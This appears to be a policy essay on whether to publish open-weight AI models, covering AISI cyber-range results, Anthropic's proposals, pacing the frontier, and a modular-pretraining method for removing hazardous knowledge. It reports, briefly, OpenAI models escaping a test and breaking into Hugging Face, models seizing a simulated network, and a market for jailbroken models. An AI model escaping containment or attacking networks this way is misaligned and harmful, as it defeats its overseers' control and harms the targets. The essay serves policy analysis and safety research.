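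Suppose that OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6 Astra. AISI has built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which belongs to a fictional research company and has three separate sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on its machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control of the research section in every run they completed, although AISI had not planted a route for them to find. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best closed models in the summer, failed every time, so probably no open model can do this yet.

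The test was easier than an attack on a real company in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, no security staff were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting point than AISI had intended. The NCSC cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The result still shows an ability that no downloadable model has today, and that OpenAI can currently monitor and restrict. A developer that released the weights of a model with this ability could not say that criminals already had it.

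A weaker version of the argument still holds. If open models keep trailing the best closed models by about six months, criminals will get a similar ability in 2027 whatever OpenAI does, and publishing the weights would only bring the date forward. But AISI describes those months as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair software before attackers get equivalent tools. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders for this purpose. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The six-month lag is also an average of past releases. Open developers could fall further behind, and a release would then deprive defenders of much more than six months of preparation.

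Most of OSI and OFAI's argument about control and costs needs only a model that matches the Chinese ones.

### Anthropic's position

On 27 July, three days after the technology companies' letter supporting open weights, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop misuse by terrorists and criminals, who are rarely legitimate American businesses.

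Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models stronger than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. For this it makes no difference whether the weights are public, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be a secret one. His second fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, together with models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Here he thinks open weights may carry a higher risk than closed ones, wherever they come from. He proposed three measures:

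- Keep powerful chips and the machines that make them from being sold or smuggled to China.
- Deter industrial-scale distillation of American models.
- Require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones from startups and universities.

The first two would benefit Anthropic commercially by slowing its Chinese competitors, which are the main source of strong open models. The third would bind Anthropic as well. It could amount to a ban on particular open models, though not on open models as a category. In June, Amodei had asked for governments to have the power to block models that fail independent tests, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*. If that power covered open releases, the strongest open models would be the most likely to fail the tests.

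The same test can fairly produce different results for open and closed models. A tester can take account of the filters and monitoring around a closed model, but has to assume that somebody will remove an open model's safeguards, and so has to judge what it can do without them. The developer of an open model also can't repair the published copies if a problem turns up after release. Both points make the case for testing before release at least as strong for open models as for closed ones. But a government could misuse the procedure by setting the threshold so low that ordinary open models failed.

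Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work, so Beijing would have to agree. He thinks it might, at least about biological weapons. Britain's foreign intelligence chief, Blaise Metreweli, made a similar point in a speech on 5 December: "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere" (Associated Press, *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead*, 2026). Testing only American developers' models would do little about models like GLM-5.3. But it could still keep an American company from publishing something much stronger, and the strongest models are currently American. As long as that lead lasts, a purely national test is more useful than Amodei's remark suggests.

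### Slowing the frontier and opening it

The day after Anthropic's reply, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow the most advanced AI development. A few days later it had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026). Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", also called for slower progress.

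A country could slow its best laboratories and still encourage them to publish older models, since how fast new capabilities appear is a separate issue from who gets the existing ones. Slower progress might even make releases safer, because evaluators would have more time to test each model and defenders more time to repair software before anyone published the weights of an equivalent one.

The conflict appears when open developers don't slow down too. Suppose open models trail closed ones by six months and both groups have been improving at the same speed. If the closed laboratories halve their speed and the open developers keep theirs, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after a year. From then on, a slowdown works only if the open developers join it, and most of the leading ones are Chinese. They might slow down anyway, to the extent that they learn from closed models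 by distillation, but nobody has measured how much of their progress depends on it.

Publishing the weights of the very best models would make pacing harder still. Anyone with enough chips could continue training from those weights, and a government checking compliance would have to watch all of them instead of a few companies. But an open model well behind the frontier does little to speed up frontier development, so Amodei's proposal conflicts with the heading of OSI's post but much less with the text below it.

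### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Supporters of open models reply that defenders need the same tools as attackers. The July letter went further and said that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The usual example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the intrusion by OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* adds that the network company Cisco has released open-weight models for finding flaws in code. In the same article, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more.

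This is true when defenders can share a fix quickly. If somebody uses an open model to find a flaw in a popular program, one fix can protect every user who installs it, but many don't install it for months. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls Delangue's claim overstated because hospitals can't adapt within a week as ransomware gangs can. Martin reports that David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, has also warned that AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

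The supporters' argument is weaker for biology than for software. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. A hospital with the same model would still need the vaccine. He presents this as a worry for testers to investigate, not as an established fact. Still, the letter's general claim would need evidence from biology too, and its supporters have mostly argued from software.

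Defenders also don't always need published weights. The group that used Mythos Preview got a stronger tool than any open model of the time. But Anthropic chose the group's members, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never be invited. Open models help these defenders most. A good open model somewhat behind the frontier is much better for them than none, and it adds little for attackers who already have GLM-5.3.

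### Whether outside inspection makes a model safer

In July, O'Brien argued on OSI's behalf that American researchers and government evaluators can examine a model only if they can get it. AISI's and CAISI's work at least partly supports him. They could test Chinese models as they chose because the developers had published the weights or were about to, and Anthropic and Irregular could do the same with GLM-5.3. Researchers outside government can repeat these tests. They can't fully repeat tests of a closed model if the developer switched off its safeguards only for selected testers.

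However, finding a problem through inspection doesn't fix it in the copies people already have. It is now public knowledge that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Z.ai could publish a better version, but attackers would keep the old one because the weak safeguards help them. Users of open source software, by contrast, usually want the repaired version because the flaw puts them at risk.

Inspection is therefore most useful before release. A developer could give the weights to several independent laboratories and let them publish their findings before deciding whether to release the model to everyone. This would provide much of the scrutiny OSI wants, but it would not let researchers study a model without permission, which OSI also wants.

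### Whether closed models are any safer

Closed models also carry security risks. Insurance Business' *Anthropic AI used in state backed hacking* describes an espionage campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code system to find weaknesses and collect passwords. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face without any criminal's help. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets now sell jailbroken models and AI hacking services. Mozilla's Krikorian asked in the title of an article whether open source AI is really the dangerous path.

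These cases raise the baseline risk and so lower the marginal risk of an open release. But a closed developer still has a chance to limit the damage, even if it sometimes notices too late. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign and disrupted it. Z.ai could not have done the same if the group had been running a copy of GLM-5.3 on its own machines. Anthropic also withdrew Fable 5 for all users in June, though it did so on a government's orders and not because of an attack.

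Misuse of closed models is also better documented than misuse of open ones. We know about misuse of Claude because Anthropic can see it and chooses to report it. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that skilled attackers may pick open models to avoid that monitoring. A longer list of incidents with closed models therefore doesn't show that open models cause less harm, and without a similar list for open models, we can't tell from the public record how much harm they cause.

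### Whether safety rules would protect incumbents

According to Axios, David Sacks and other critics warned that closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep competitors out. Sacks later said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

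Both can be right, since an industry can thrive under rules that only large firms can afford. A thorough safety test costs a developer about the same whether it has ten customers or ten million, so it is a bigger burden for a small one. Amodei's exemption for less capable models would spare most startups and universities, but not a startup that had just become good enough to compete with Anthropic, which is when Sacks's complaint matters most. A government could deal with much of this by paying for the tests, as Britain and the United States already do when AISI and CAISI evaluate models.

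In July O'Brien of OSI and Krikorian of Mozilla both questioned the closed laboratories' motives. They may have been right about some companies, but a company can profit from a rule that is also sensible. How the rule defines the models it covers matters more. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, recommends that regulators look at capability, risk and enforceable controls, and not at openness alone. Such a rule would not restrict Ergo and Muse Glimmer if they met its standards, and would give a closed laboratory no advantage over an open developer whose model was harmless.

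### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer could avoid part of this dispute by publishing a model that never learned the dangerous material. The simplest way is to leave the relevant texts out of the training data. But vaccine researchers need a model that knows virology, so the developer would have to train a second model for them. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both models from a single training run. Most of the team work at the software firm AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic.

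They call their method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A language model consists of many layers, and each layer contains a large block of weights that holds much of what the model knows. The team added small extra blocks, or modules, one for each restricted subject and each about a tenth as large as the main block. They labelled the training text by subject and then treated it in two ways:

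- Ordinary text always changes the main weights. Some of the time the program also switches on one module at random, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
- Text on a restricted subject always changes that subject's module, but changes the main weights only some of the time, about half in the main experiment.

Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the virology module. Each layer adds up the outputs of its main block and of whichever modules are on:

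layer output = main block + modules that are switched on

A company that hosts its own model could switch on the virology module only for approved laboratories. Before an open release, it would delete the module from the files.

In the main experiment, the team trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They scored each model by how well it predicted new text on a subject. A score of 0.6 means the model did as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. No model scores zero on a removed subject, because knowing general English helps it predict text such as a virology paper.

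GRAM's scores were close to those of models trained on filtered data, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. The team wanted five versions of the model, one with no restricted subject and four with one each. GRAM needed a fifth of the computing that separate training runs would have taken. When half the labels were missing, GRAM did better than filtering, averaging 0.60 on removed subjects compared with 0.85 for filtering. Filtering leaves unlabelled virology papers in the main training text, whereas GRAM seems to collect much of what the model learns from them in the module.

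The team also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, and far better than a method that tries to remove knowledge after training. The removal was more complete in larger models, across sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

These results are encouraging for an early method, but the largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and Ergo has 1.1 trillion, over 200 times as many. The team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and one of the results at 5 billion was out of line with the rest. They measured how well the models predicted text, but didn't test whether the models could help with a dangerous task. They also haven't tested how GRAM works with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Half a million tokens is also a small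 amount of text, and Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power could recover part of the knowledge, even from a model trained on filtered data.

The cost saving matters only to a developer that wants several versions. A university that plans to publish one open model and no other version could filter its data and train once, if its labels are good.

The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that nobody can make a model that can repair computers but not attack them, since both take the same knowledge, just as a doctor who can treat poisoning knows how to poison. His argument is convincing for cybersecurity, where finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. Roland and colleagues concede that a clean separation may be impossible when subjects overlap this much. The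 argument is less convincing for virology, which a coding assistant or a tool for summarising contracts doesn't need. Modules may therefore help more against the biological attacks that Amodei fears than against the cyberattacks that the NCSC is already seeing.
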